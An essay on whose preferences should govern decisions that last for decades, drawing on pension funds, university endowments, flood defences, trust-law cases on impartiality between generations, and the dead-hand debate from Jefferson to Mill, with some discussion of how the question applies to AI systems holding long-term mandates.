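# Whose preferences should govern long-lived AI decisions when generations disagree and values change

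## What makes a decision long-lived, and whose preferences could govern it?

Some decisions still have effects after the people who made them have retired or died. Pension funds buy assets that will earn money for thirty years, universities set how much of their savings to spend, and cities build defences against floods that may come in the 2070s. The decision-makers in these bodies act on behalf of a person or group, called the principal. Over a few decades, people join and leave the group, disagree with one another, and in some cases change their minds. Law, ethics and economics have each had to deal with whose preferences a decision should follow when the people behind it differ across time, and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same question.

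### A railway, a university and a sea wall

In November 2010 the British government approved the sale of the High Speed 1 railway business to two Canadian pension funds. The line runs from London to the Channel Tunnel. *High Speed 1*, the transport secretary's statement to Parliament, set out the terms (Hammond, 2010). Borealis Infrastructure, which invests for Ontario's municipal employees, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan took half each, and together paid just under £2.1 billion for a 30-year concession. They could charge train companies for using the track and stations, and had to maintain the line to modern standards. When the concession ends, in about 2040, the railway goes back to the government.

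Teachers in Ontario did not vote on any of this. According to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *2025 Annual Report*, managers choose the investments, and a board oversees them in the interests of all the plan's beneficiaries. Two sponsors, the teachers' federation and the provincial government, appoint the board and decide what members pay in and what they receive. Since 1990, members' contributions have supplied 9.7% of the plan's funding, employers' contributions 10.5%, and investment returns the rest. The benefits go to 346,000 working and retired teachers and to their survivors. A teacher who started work at 25 in 2010 will be 55 when the concession ends, and could be drawing a pension in the 2070s. Claude Lamoureux, who ran the plan until 2007, said that its managers had to look "50 to 100 years ahead".

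Who pays if investments do badly is a separate choice that the sponsors can make years later. Before 2008, working teachers would have borne the burden of a large loss through higher contributions. The sponsors then made part of pensioners' inflation increases depend on the plan's health, for benefits earned after 2009. By the plan's own estimate, a 10% market loss in 2025, with no reserve to absorb it, would have left a deficit of C$24 billion. Either a 5.4% increase in the contribution rate for both members and employers or a 26% cut in the level of conditional inflation protection would have closed it. The higher rate would have affected people still working, while the cut would also have affected retirees, except for benefits they earned before 2010.

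A university's decision about its endowment looks smaller. An endowment is a fund that supports an institution's purpose over a long or unlimited time, mostly through investment returns. According to AAU, an association of American research universities, university endowments come from donations and pay for student aid, research and much else. The governing board usually sets the spending rate, which is the share of the fund that the university withdraws each year. NACUBO, the American association of university business officers, put the average rate at 4.9% for the year to June 2025. Withdrawals totaled $33.4 billion, nearly half of which went to students.

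Small differences in the spending rate move money between generations of students. Suppose an endowment of $253.6 million, the median in the NACUBO survey, earns an assumed 5% a year after inflation. If the board spends 5%, the fund keeps its value and each year's students receive about $12.7 million in today's money. If the board spends 6%, the first year's students receive $15.2 million, but the fund shrinks by 1% a year. The yearly payment falls below $12.7 million after about eighteen years and is about $9.2 million after fifty. Many of the donors gave their money long ago, and the later students who receive less because of the higher rate were not there when the board chose it.

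The sea wall is in Norfolk, Virginia, where the city council agreed in 2023 to build storm defences with the US Army Corps of Engineers. Virginia Mercury's *Cost of Norfolk floodwall project balloons to $6 billion* (2026) traces the estimate from $1.4 billion, when the Corps first presented the project, to $6.1 billion. Federal taxpayers are to cover 65%, according to the local public broadcaster WHRO (2026), and the council wants the state to pay half of the rest. Completion has slipped to 2037, or to 2040 according to WTKR's *Estimated cost of Norfolk flood project more than doubles to $6.1 billion*. The Corps estimated in 2019 that without the project a major storm in 2075 could flood nearly all of the city's interior. Today's taxpayers would be paying to protect residents who are mostly children now or not yet born.

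Congress requires the project's benefits to exceed its costs, and property values are the main measure of benefit. The Virginia Mercury reports that the plan puts a wall up to 16.5 feet high through the wealthier Freemason district, where residents object to losing the waterfront, but none along the shore of the historically Black Southside, where lower-income residents want one.

A decision is long-lived, in the sense that matters here, when its effects last long enough for other people to replace those concerned and the newcomers cannot easily undo them. A long time span is not enough by itself. The two Canadian funds held their 30-year railway for about seven years. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *Strategic review concludes with sale of High Speed 1* announced its transfer to a group of buyers that included South Korea's national pension service, so the sale price will still affect Ontario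 teachers in 2040, while the railway itself may affect Korean savers. A university can revise its spending rate every year. Norfolk's council can refuse to pay at any point, and the Corps may then stop work unless a senior official finds that continuing is in the national interest. But nobody can recover the capital a university has already spent or the money a city has spent on concrete.

Waiting can also be a long-lived decision. The Thames Barrier should protect London until 2070, according to the Environment Agency's *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk*, and its replacement must be working by then. The agency has moved the deadline for choosing that replacement from 2050 to 2040 to leave time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Most of the officials who choose the replacement will have left their posts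 before it is in use.

### Trustees, beneficiaries and kinds of pension

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from trust law. In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). Beneficiaries can include people who will qualify only later, such as a teacher whom a school will hire in 2035. A trustee is the standard example of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to use entrusted power for others' benefit rather than their own. The law has detailed rules on what this duty requires when beneficiaries' interests conflict. The people who give instructions are not always the people who benefit. A donor may attach conditions to a gift and take nothing out of it, while the Norfolk resident of 2075 will benefit from a wall without having instructed anyone to build it.

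The Law Commission's *Background Material on the Law of Pension Investment* (2016) describes two main types of pension in the United Kingdom. In a defined-benefit scheme, the employer promises a pension based on salary and length of service. A common formula gives one eightieth of final salary for each year worked, so forty years of work earn a pension of half that salary. If the investments fall short, the employer usually has to put in more. A defined-contribution scheme promises no set income. Each member's pension depends on how their own contributions have performed, and the member bears the risk. Members may choose their investments, but most don't and end up in a default fund.

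Defined-contribution members have separate pots, so a provider could in principle invest each one according to that member's preferences. A defined-benefit scheme backs all its promised pensions with one pool of assets, so a single investment policy has to serve everyone from the newest recruit to the oldest widow.

ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance factors that investors may use in choosing investments or voting their shares, such as a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of workers. Investors may consider these factors because they affect returns or because of a moral view, and much of the argument about ESG is over which reason investors are acting on.

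### Three ways for opinion to differ across time

A fund's members may seem to want something different from what members wanted before for at least three reasons. Different cohorts (people who were born, or who joined, at about the same time) may disagree while all of them are alive, without anyone changing their mind. Individuals may change their minds. Or the membership may turn over, so that the average view shifts because the members are different people, which demographers call cohort replacement.

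A hypothetical fund shows how much replacement alone can change a group's preferences. The fund asks its 1,000 working and retired members whether it should sell its oil and gas shares, even at some cost to returns. Everyone answers yes or no, and nobody ever changes their answer. Within each cohort, the members who leave are divided between yes and no in the same proportions as those who stay.

| When members joined | Members in 2025 | In favour of selling | Members in 2045 | In favour of selling |
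|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | 600 | 180 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| 2005–2024 | 400 | 240 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| 2025–2044 | – | – | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| All members | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

A 58% majority against selling has become a 62% majority for it. Overall support is the average of each cohort's support, weighted by its share of the membership, and only the shares have changed. Even among the 500 people who belonged to the fund in both years, a majority now favors selling, 270 to 230, because most of the older objectors have gone.

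Persuasion could have produced the same change. If the original 1,000 members had all stayed and 200 opponents had been persuaded, support would also have risen from 42% to 62%. But then members who bound the fund in 2025 would have changed their minds, whereas in the table nobody did. A trustee who wants to know whether an old instruction has lost its support would have reason to care which of these happened. Two opinion polls twenty years apart will not show the difference unless the pollsters also record when each person was born or joined.

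Attitudes in real populations shift both through generational turnover and through individuals changing their minds. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, used repeated surveys to separate these two effects for American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, turnover steadily and individual change erratically. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, followed the same people between 2006 and 2014 on 183 attitudes and behaviours. The results were complex, but they fit the idea that people have settled dispositions better than the idea that people actively update their views.

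Value change, strictly, is a change in what people care about. People can also choose differently because their circumstances or their beliefs about the facts have changed, even though their values have not. For example, a worker who holds shares at 30 and moves into bonds at 64 may care about the same things throughout but have less time left to recover from a crash.

### Preferences and interests

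A preference is what someone wants or would choose over something else, while an interest is what is good for them, whether they want it or not. A young worker may prefer to save nothing and still have an interest in being able to afford food at 75.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, interests, and values. Gabriel's objections to relying on revealed preferences apply equally to a pension fund: people sometimes want what harms them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt to deprivation, so someone with little may have stopped hoping for more. Relying on interests avoids some of these problems, but it does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's,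 or whether to count the interests of people not yet born.

The difference between preferences and interests matters in practice when decisions last decades. Nobody can ask the Norfolk residents of 2075 what they prefer, but we can be fairly confident that they will need dry houses. But someone living now has to judge their interests, and may mistake present tastes for permanent needs.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is a proxy for a person's values and a poor target in itself. In the invented fund, one member might vote to sell the oil shares out of concern for the climate, and another because they expect oil to lose money. A rise in the oil price could change the second member's vote without changing either member's values.

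### Who or what could have the last word

Arguments over long-lived decisions keep returning to five possible authorities:

- The founder, meaning whoever set up the fund and laid down its purpose. The fund exists because of the founder's terms, and others may have relied on them.
- Present members, through votes, surveys or representatives. They have a stake now, and decision-makers can ask them what they want.
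- Future members, as best anyone can predict their preferences. They will live with the results for longest.
- The interests of all members, present and future, whatever any of them happen to want.
- A standard independent of anyone's preferences, such as a moral principle or a rule about rights.

These can give different answers even in a case as simple as the invented fund in 2025. Suppose its founding document tells the trustees to pay pensions and does not mention oil. A trustee who followed the founder would consider only what pays the pensions. One who followed present members would keep the oil shares, because members favor keeping them by 58% to 42%, and one who followed a correct forecast of the members of 2045 would sell them. A trustee guided by all members' interests would need to know how much selling would reduce returns and how much, if at all, it would reduce harm to the members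 themselves. An independent standard could support either choice. It might forbid profiting from serious damage even if every member approved, or forbid using other people's retirement money for moral causes even if most of them asked for it.

Existing institutions tend to combine these authorities. In Ontario, the sponsors bargain over contributions, while the board must serve all beneficiaries. Norfolk's elected council votes on the money, but a federal cost-benefit test, which no resident chose, influences where the wall goes. Somebody still has to decide which authority prevails when they conflict.

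AI makes the question more pressing because a system can keep applying one instruction for decades, and at great scale, after the people who gave it have gone. The membership of a human board changes. One member of the Ontario teachers' board left at the end of 2025 after eight years and two others joined in 2026, and each arrival is a chance to reconsider how the board reads the fund's mandate (the instructions and limits under which it acts). Software that took over a mandate in 2026 might still be applying the same reading in 2046 unless someone stepped in, and if many funds used the same system, one cohort's choice or one developer's mistake would recur in all of them. Gabriel quotes a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". Over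 forty years, the people using the machine will change. Gabriel adds that very fast systems may leave no room for continuous human direction and would have to make sound decisions by default. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one period's values stay in force because the means of revising them have weakened or disappeared. However, an instruction to a machine can include an order to consult the members again every five years, and software is much easier to change than a sea wall, provided that somebody still has the authority to change it.

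## What does the law require of trustees when generations of beneficiaries conflict?

The duty of impartiality, which Canadian lawyers call even-handedness, requires a trustee to give fair consideration to different classes of beneficiaries, present and future. It grew out of disputes between generations of beneficiaries, which judges were settling long before pension funds existed. The better-known duty of loyalty requires the trustee to act only for the beneficiaries, but it is little help when they want different things from the same money, because the trustee owes loyalty to all of them.

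### Income for one generation, capital for the next

In the oldest version of this problem, a man leaves property in trust for his widow during her life and then for his grandchildren. The widow receives the income, such as interest and dividends, and the grandchildren later receive the capital. She therefore benefits most from investments that pay a lot now, even if they lose value over time, while the grandchildren benefit most from investments that pay little but grow.

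In *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802), the estate included government annuities that would pay only for a fixed number of years. If the estate had kept them, the person with the life interest would have drawn generous payments and the people next in line could have inherited very little. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, ruled that the annuities should be sold and the money put into permanent government stock. A will could override the rule, and Parliament abolished it for new English trusts in 2013.

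After the South Sea Bubble, the stock market crash of 1720, English courts confined trustees to government debt and mortgages, according to Waitzer and Sarro in *The Public Fiduciary*. As recently as the 1970s, many Americans still thought shares too risky for a trust. That caution was not neutral between generations, because permanent government debt keeps its value in money terms but not against inflation.

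Suppose a trust has £1 million to invest for 25 years while prices rise by 3% a year. It can buy bonds that pay 5% a year and return the £1 million at the end, or shares that pay a 2% dividend, with both the price and the dividend growing by 4% a year.

| | Bonds | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the first year | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Income in the 25th year | £50,000 | £51,000 |
| Total income over 25 years, in today's money | £871,000 | £546,000 |
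| Capital at the end | £1,000,000 | £2,666,000 |
| Capital at the end, in today's money | £478,000 | £1,273,000 |

In today's money, the widow is about £325,000 better off with bonds and the grandchildren are about £795,000 better off with shares. The shares first pay her more than the bonds in the 25th year.

The trustee could compromise by putting 66% of the money into shares and the rest into bonds. The capital would then end up worth what it was at the start, after inflation, and the widow would receive about £30,300 in the first year. Alternatively, the trustee could hold only shares and sell a few each year to pay her 3% of the fund's value. Her income would start at £30,000 and rise with prices, and the capital would again keep its value. Over the 25 years she would receive about £70,000 more in today's money than from the mixture, though she and the grandchildren would both depend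 entirely on the stock market. Older trust law did not allow this second approach, because it treated any rise in the share price as capital. Most American states now give trustees some power to use it. The trustee then has to choose a spending rate, as a university does with its endowment.

*Nestle v National Westminster Bank* tested how far a trustee must go to protect the later generation. William Nestle died in 1922 and left his money in trust, with a bank as trustee. His widow and sons received the income, and in 1986 his granddaughter inherited what remained, about £269,000. She argued that it would have been worth more than £1 million if the bank had invested it properly. In 1992 the Court of Appeal criticised the bank for misunderstanding its investment powers and not reviewing the portfolio regularly, but rejected her claim because she had not proved that a competent trustee would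 have left her with more.

The trial judge, Leonard Hoffmann, had already said that a trustee must act fairly towards the two generations. He preferred this to the traditional picture of a trustee holding the scales equally between them, because scales suggest "a weighing of known quantities", whereas an investor has to predict. A trustee could take into account that the widow was poor and the heir young and well off, and no mechanical rule required the trustee to preserve the capital's real value. On this view, the 66% mixture in the example is one of several fair answers. A trustee could lawfully choose more bonds if the widow was in hardship, or more shares if she had plenty of other money.

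### The miners' pension scheme

Pension trustees have thousands of beneficiaries rather than a single family. The leading English case on their investment duties, *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, reached the High Court in 1984. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines, appointed half the trustees of the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme, and the National Union of Mineworkers appointed the other half. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped investing abroad and kept out of oil and gas, which competed with coal. The Coal Board's trustees asked the court what to do. Jackman (2025), in *Superannuation trustees’ duty to make money for their beneficiaries*, recounts that Arthur Scargill, the union's president, argued the case in person over nine days during the opening weeks of the miners' strike.

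The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against Scargill. He started from the principle that trustees must serve "present and future beneficiaries" and treat different classes of them impartially. When a trust exists to pay people money, he said, their best interests are normally their best financial interests, so trustees must seek the best return for the risk involved. They must put aside their own political and moral views, however strongly they hold them. He allowed an exception for rare trusts whose beneficiaries all share a strict moral objection to some kind of investment.

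The union's trustees said that they too were acting for the beneficiaries, since a scheme that supported British industry and coal would help miners. Megarry thought this benefit far too speculative and remote. He also pointed out that most of the beneficiaries had left the industry and that some, such as miners' widows and children, had never worked in it. The policy might have helped a 30-year-old miner keep his job, but a 70-year-old widow would have shared the risk of a narrower portfolio and gained nothing.

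Jackman, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, describes the case as the first clear statement of a principle that Australia's Parliament did not fully write into its pensions legislation until 2021. But Megarry did not have to choose between old and young beneficiaries, because his finding that the restrictions served union policy was enough to decide the case. The phrase "present and future beneficiaries" is good authority for the view that future beneficiaries count, but the judgment gives no guidance on how much.

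### A surplus that went to some members only

In *Edge and Others v Pension Ombudsman and Another* (1999), the Court of Appeal considered a choice between groups of beneficiaries. The pension funds of Britain's industrial training boards had a surplus and faced tax on it. The trustees used part of it to reduce contributions and improve the pensions of people still at work, who received extra years of service credit worth £6.6 million, according to the law firm CMS's *The duties of trustees and employers*. Existing pensioners received no improvement, and some complained to the Pensions Ombudsman, who rules on complaints about British schemes.

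The Ombudsman agreed that the trustees did not have to share the surplus equally. But he said that a decision to leave people out must not come from "undue partiality" towards those who gained, and he found that this one did. The trustees had defended it partly by arguing that pensioners had received improvements in the past. He ordered them to run the scheme on its old rules and try to collect the contributions that members and employers had not paid. He also found a conflict of interest, because some trustees were employees who stood to gain from the change, according to CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman 1* (1999).

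The High Court overturned the Pensions Ombudsman's decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed. According to CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman 3* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that impartiality is no more than the ordinary duty of trustees to use their powers fairly and for their proper purpose. Trustees must consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. If they do, they can't be faulted merely because the result favours employers, workers or pensioners over the others. Jackman describes an earlier test that the court also approved. It requires trustees to ask themselves the correct questions, understand the law and the scheme's rules, weigh all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones, and avoid any decision that no reasonable body of trustees could reach.

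The Ombudsman's approach had some merit. Pensioners have little bargaining power because they cannot strike or threaten to take a job elsewhere, and in this case some of the people who decided to leave them out stood to benefit. If "fair consideration" can end with one group getting £6.6 million of improvements and another getting nothing, the duty may seem to offer the second group little protection. But under the Ombudsman's test, the reviewer decides how much partiality is undue, and so in effect becomes the trustee. There may be many sensible ways to use a surplus, including keeping the employers solvent so that they can go on contributing, and a requirement to give every group something would rule out many of them. The court left the weighing to the trustees, and later disputes over climate risk have had to start from that position.

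American law is now similar. Section 79 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, requires trustees to act impartially and with due regard for the different interests that the trust's terms create. This duty applies to investing and paying out money, consulting beneficiaries, and keeping them informed. According to the commentary, impartiality does not necessarily mean equal treatment. An impartial trustee puts a widow's comfort first if the trust's terms say to.

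The Supreme Court brought the idea of impartiality into American pension law in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), a case mainly about an employer's lies to its workers. Varity, a farm machinery maker, moved its loss-making businesses into a new company and persuaded about 1,500 employees to transfer by assuring them that their benefits were safe. The new company was insolvent from the start and collapsed within two years. The justices held, six to three, that Varity had broken its duty of loyalty and that the employees could sue for individual relief. Some feared that such suits would push plan administrators into paying doubtful claims. The majority replied that trust law recognises the need "to preserve assets to satisfy future, as well as present, claims". Used this way, impartiality protects an administrator who refuses a present member's claim in order to preserve assets for later members.

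### Members who will retire after 2050

Since 2018, young members of pension funds have tried to use trustees' duties to make funds take long-term climate risk seriously. They argue that a fund that ignores this risk may look healthy while its older members draw their pensions, and leave later retirees with the losses.

Mark McVeigh was 23 when he sued Rest, an Australian retirement fund, in 2018 over its climate risk disclosures and an alleged breach of its duties to him. In a 2020 settlement, Rest agreed to identify, measure, manage and disclose the financial risks of climate change, according to CCLI's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026), an analysis by a Canadian climate law centre. McVeigh got much of what he wanted, but the settlement binds only him and Rest, and no judge decided what Rest owed to its younger members.

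Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, members of Britain's Universities Superannuation Scheme, sued over its lack of a plan to sell its fossil fuel investments. They brought a derivative claim, suing on behalf of the scheme's trustee company over wrongs its own directors had allegedly done to it. The courts had rejected the claim by 2023 because the two members could not show any immediate financial loss, according to *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Climate Risk Case* (2025), a briefing by Ecojustice, an environmental law charity bringing a similar case in Canada. The briefing also describes a suit by members of three New York City retirement plans who objected to the plans' sale of fossil fuel holdings. They lost because poor returns would not reduce their defined-benefit pensions.

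Timing therefore makes it hard to enforce the duty on behalf of later generations. A young member who sues early cannot yet show a loss. Nestle's granddaughter, who sued after sixty years, had a disappointing inheritance but could not prove what a better trustee would have earned.

The four young Canadians who sued the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board (CPP Investments) in October 2025 have avoided part of this problem by not asking for money. They want the Ontario Superior Court to declare what duties the fund owes contributors and to order it to disclose more about how it handles climate risk. The fund invests compulsory contributions from workers outside Quebec, who have no say in its investments. According to *Legal Challenge to Protect CPP from Climate Risk*, a guide to the case by the campaign group Shift, the applicants can first draw their pensions in 2058 (Rav Singh), 2066 (Chloe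 Tse), 2068 (Travis Olson) and 2069 (Aliya Hirji).

Part of the applicants' complaint is about how the fund estimated its climate losses. National Magazine's *Young claimants take CPP to court over climate risks* reports that the fund, in its 2025 annual report, estimated that a "hothouse world", with warming of three degrees or more, might cut its value by up to 4%. The applicants say the commercial tool behind this estimate leaves out tipping points and knock-on effects. Ecojustice notes that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund found the tool's estimates of physical damage "implausibly low", and that the Canadian fund's own earlier estimates, made with other methods, were as high as 15%.

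The 4% figure also covers 75 years of losses, discounted to their value today. At a 6% discount rate, for example, a dollar lost in 2068 would count as about nine cents in 2026. Discounting is a normal way to value a portfolio, but it is a poor test of fairness between age groups because the years that matter most to Olson and Hirji barely affect the total.

The applicants also allege that by financing companies that are expanding fossil fuel production, the fund worsens climate change and so endangers the rest of its portfolio. This is harder to prove, because if the fund sold its shares, somebody else would buy them, and the companies might produce just as much oil.

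The allegation about generations rests on even-handedness. Karine Péloffy, one of the applicants' lawyers, set out their view of this duty in Net Zero Investor's *Climate fiduciaries* (2026). In their view, the fund must not favour or disadvantage one class without proper justification, must balance near-term needs against future wealth, and must consider whether it is transferring risk from one generation to another. None of this requires equal outcomes, and all of it could fit within *Edge* if an Ontario court chose to follow the English approach. A legal opinion by the Canadian pension lawyer Randy Bauslaugh, which CCLI discusses, gives the applicants some support. It advises that pension fiduciaries must balance risk and return between generations over periods that may exceed a human lifetime. It also says that they may not use pension money for social aims, so the applicants must base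 their case on financial risk.

In response to the lawsuit, CPP Investments said the law requires it to seek the highest return "without undue risk of loss" and to manage the money in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries. It said that it already considers climate change where relevant to an investment, and that an attack on the fund was an attack on the retirement security of 22 million Canadians.

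In court, CPP Investments has gone further, arguing that it has no fiduciary relationship with the applicants or any other contributor or beneficiary, according to Shift's *Statement* (2026). Shift supports the applicants, but its account matches a news report by Brezden (2026), *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty*, which describes the argument as a denial of any "direct" duty. Cynthia Williams, a law professor whom Shift quotes, called the claim "extraordinary" and said it appeared to contradict decades of pensions law.

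Parliament can require a public body to manage money in the best interests of 22 million people without giving each of them a right to sue over it. Waitzer and Sarro point out that company directors owe their duties to the company, whereas trustees owe theirs to individual beneficiaries. If the fund is more like a public corporation than a trustee, it may answer to the finance ministers who oversee it rather than to Chloe Tse. Her pension will also depend on a formula in legislation rather than on a personal share of the fund.

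But Canada's Supreme Court has taken a broader view of fiduciary duties than courts elsewhere. In *Guerin v The Queen* (1984), it said that such a duty depends on the nature of the relationship, not on whether it fits a recognised category such as trusteeship. One party must have discretionary power over another's interests and an obligation to use it for the other's benefit. An investment board's relationship with contributors who must pay in and cannot choose the investments seems to fit that description well. In a later case, the court added that governments owe fiduciary duties only in limited circumstances. A judge will have to decide how far that limit applies to an investment board at arm's length from government.

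The fund raised the argument in a motion to strike, which asks a judge to end a case early because it could not succeed even if the alleged facts were true. The court heard the motion on 12 November 2026, according to Shift's *Protect our pensions* (2026), and no ruling had appeared by early December. If the fund wins, the applicants may never learn whether it has treated younger contributors fairly, and even if it loses, they will still have to prove their case at a full hearing. Because they also rely on the fund's duties under its statute, a ruling that it is not their fiduciary would not necessarily end the case.

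### Who must count, and for how much

Where the duty of impartiality applies, the trustee must consider everyone with an interest under the trust's terms, including those who will qualify only later, and nobody else. Mining towns did not count in *Cowan*, and a pension trustee owes nothing under this duty to a child in 2070 who will never join the scheme. Trustees must mainly consider people's interests, not their preferences. The Ombudsman and the judges in *Edge* disagreed about much, but neither suggested that the trustees should have held a vote.

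The duty also governs how trustees decide. If a third of a pension fund's members would not retire for thirty years, a board that looked only ten years ahead when choosing investments would have ignored something plainly relevant. CCLI advises trustees to match the period over which they assess risk to the ages of their members, and to record their reasons. A board that looked thirty years ahead, took advice, and still put more weight on its pensioners' security would be much safer from challenge.

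Trustees have almost complete discretion, within the trust's terms, over how much weight to give each group. Jackman explains that Australian courts judge a decision from the trustees' position at the time, and ask whether a person could reasonably justify it as being in the beneficiaries' best interests. He cites a decision of Australia's highest court that judges may intervene when trustees act arbitrarily or irresponsibly, but not when a decision is merely "unfair or unreasonable or unwise". In the example of the widow and her grandchildren, lawful choices could differ by several hundred thousand pounds for each side.

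Judges have good reasons not to set the weights between generations themselves. They see one dispute at a time, usually years later, and a fixed formula for dividing money would soon produce absurd results in some family or fund that nobody had thought of. If judges don't set the weights, the people who write the mandate may set them openly, as the Ontario teachers' sponsors did when they made part of pensioners' inflation protection depend on the plan's financial health. Board members may also apply their own sense of what is fair. Or the weights may come from a technical assumption, such as the discount rate in a climate model, that nobody on the board discussed as a choice between older and younger members.

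Legislation often leaves the same gap. Ecojustice counts more than 40 Canadian laws that use the phrase "undue risk of loss", and says there is no substantive case law on what it means. A court interpreting the phrase for CPP Investments may have to decide whether a risk that is acceptable for someone retiring next year can be undue for someone retiring in 2069.

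## How far may a founder's wishes bind later generations?

Trustees who weigh one generation against another must do so within the terms of the trust, and the person who set those terms may be long dead. Lawyers call such control the dead hand, and it governs a great deal of money. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, reports that the number of American private foundations rose from 31,171 in 1985 to 92,990 in 2011, while their assets grew from $95 billion to $641 billion, adjusted for inflation. Most of their founders intended them to last forever.

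### Jefferson, Turgot and Mill

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take its produce without using it up. When a landowner dies, he argued, society's laws decide who inherits the land and whether the heir must pay the old debts, but there is no higher society to impose such a law on a whole generation.

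Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's decisions could last. Using French mortality tables, he imagined a country where 23,994 people are born each year. It would have 348,417 inhabitants over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and proposed that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after that time. He thought a legislature could give land to a church, hospital or college only for its own generation's time. In the hypothetical pension fund that voted on its oil shares, half of the 2025 members had gone by 2045, so on Jefferson's reasoning their vote would have lapsed around then.

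Jefferson argued that it is much harder than it looks for the living to repeal a law they dislike, because factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them and representation is unequal. Opponents of an old rule have to do the work of repealing it if it continues by default, as a standing instruction to an AI system might, whereas supporters have to do the work of renewing it if it lapses by default.

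Madison had a better reply. He argued, as the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises, that when the living benefit from improvements made by the dead, they owe a debt for them. Jefferson's example was a king's generation that borrowed money to "eat, drink, and be merry", and his argument is much weaker when the money was borrowed to build a sea wall. Madison's reply also has limits, because people who benefit from the wall have reason to help pay for it but little reason to obey its builders on other matters.

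Turgot, later France's finance minister, had already attacked charitable foundations in "Foundation", a 1756 article for the French *Encyclopédie* that is collected in *Encyclopedic Liberty*. He thought that founders rarely understood the problems they wanted to solve, and that their zeal did not pass to the staff. Inspectors would not help, because they would grow idle too. His best argument is that needs change, so even a foundation that was right at the start becomes useless or harmful if it cannot change with them. Europe still had many leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared, partly because some people lived off the old foundations and defended them.

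Turgot preferred voluntary subscriptions, which donors could stop paying when the need ended. He thought governments were entitled to redirect or abolish old foundations, because short-sighted individuals had no right to chain people not yet born "to their capricious wills". He wrote that if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, the living would have to clear the graves to grow food.

John Stuart Mill agreed with Turgot about perpetuity but wanted to keep foundations. In *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), collected in *Essays on Economics and Society*, he argued that a founder should have absolute control, but only during the founder's life and for as long afterward as a prudent person can foresee. He did not fix a number of years. After a merchant named Thellusson tried to leave his fortune to accumulate for generations, Parliament stopped people from doing so. Mill asked why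 a man who was not trusted to know what would suit his own descendants in thirty years should be trusted to know how best to educate children in five hundred.

Once the founder's wishes were no longer binding, Mill would have let the legislature redirect the money, provided it protected the incomes of people who already depended on the foundation. He thought their unborn successors had no such claim, because nobody could ever identify who had lost. He wanted the legislature to put the money to good use, changing the original purpose no more than that required. Mill blamed the abuses that Turgot described on the lack of any way to revise a foundation's terms.

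### Promises, incentives and minorities

A university that accepts money for Latin scholarships has made a promise, and the donor's death does not obviously release the university from it. The donor has already kept their side of the bargain. Living donors are also affected, because they will give less if they see institutions abandon conditions as soon as a donor dies. Mill noted that the founders of London University would not have subscribed if they had thought Parliament could simply spend their money.

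Control after death also allows gifts from people who otherwise couldn't make them. Lechterman imagines an elderly supporter of a local theatre who may need her savings for medical bills. She cannot safely give much while she is alive, but she can leave the theatre whatever remains. This is a good argument for allowing conditional bequests, but a weaker one for conditions that last for ever, since she might have been just as generous if they had lapsed after fifty years.

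Mill's other reason was that majorities are often wrong and every improvement starts with a minority. An endowment can keep an unpopular school or course of lectures going at a loss until other people see its value, though it protects bad ideas just as well. It can also protect money from a government in financial trouble, which might spend in one bad year what could not be replaced in centuries.

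Lechterman adds that citizens can tolerate each other's strange charitable projects because each of them is free to have one, but later generations cannot influence or persuade the past in return. Unlike a living donor, a dead one cannot look at the results of a failing programme and change her mind. Lechterman objects to control by the dead in so far as people judge distant conditions badly. He wants to prevent the dead from obstructing the living on the basis of beliefs that have proved false, but he does not conclude that the law should abolish their control.

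### How the law limits founders

The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from 1682, limits how far ahead a donor can leave ownership unsettled. The classic form of the rule voids a gift unless it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift is made. If a woman's will leaves a house to the first of her descendants to become a doctor, the gift is void because that person might qualify more than 21 years after everyone alive at her death has died.

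Charities are largely exempt from legal limits on how long a donor's wishes can bind. A charity can hold a gift forever, and Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, notes that American courts will enforce a donor's order never to spend the original sum. He mentions a 1950s proposal by the legal scholar Lewis Simes to make such orders unenforceable after thirty years.

Some American states have done the opposite and now let private family trusts last for ever as well. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and Delaware did so for most property other than land in 1995. They hoped to attract trust business. Since 1986, a perpetual trust has also been able to protect part of a family's fortune from federal tax each time it passes to a new generation. *How Important Are Perpetual Tax Savings?* (2013) found that states with such policies held substantial trust assets, but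 that perpetual trusts probably did not account for much of the business.

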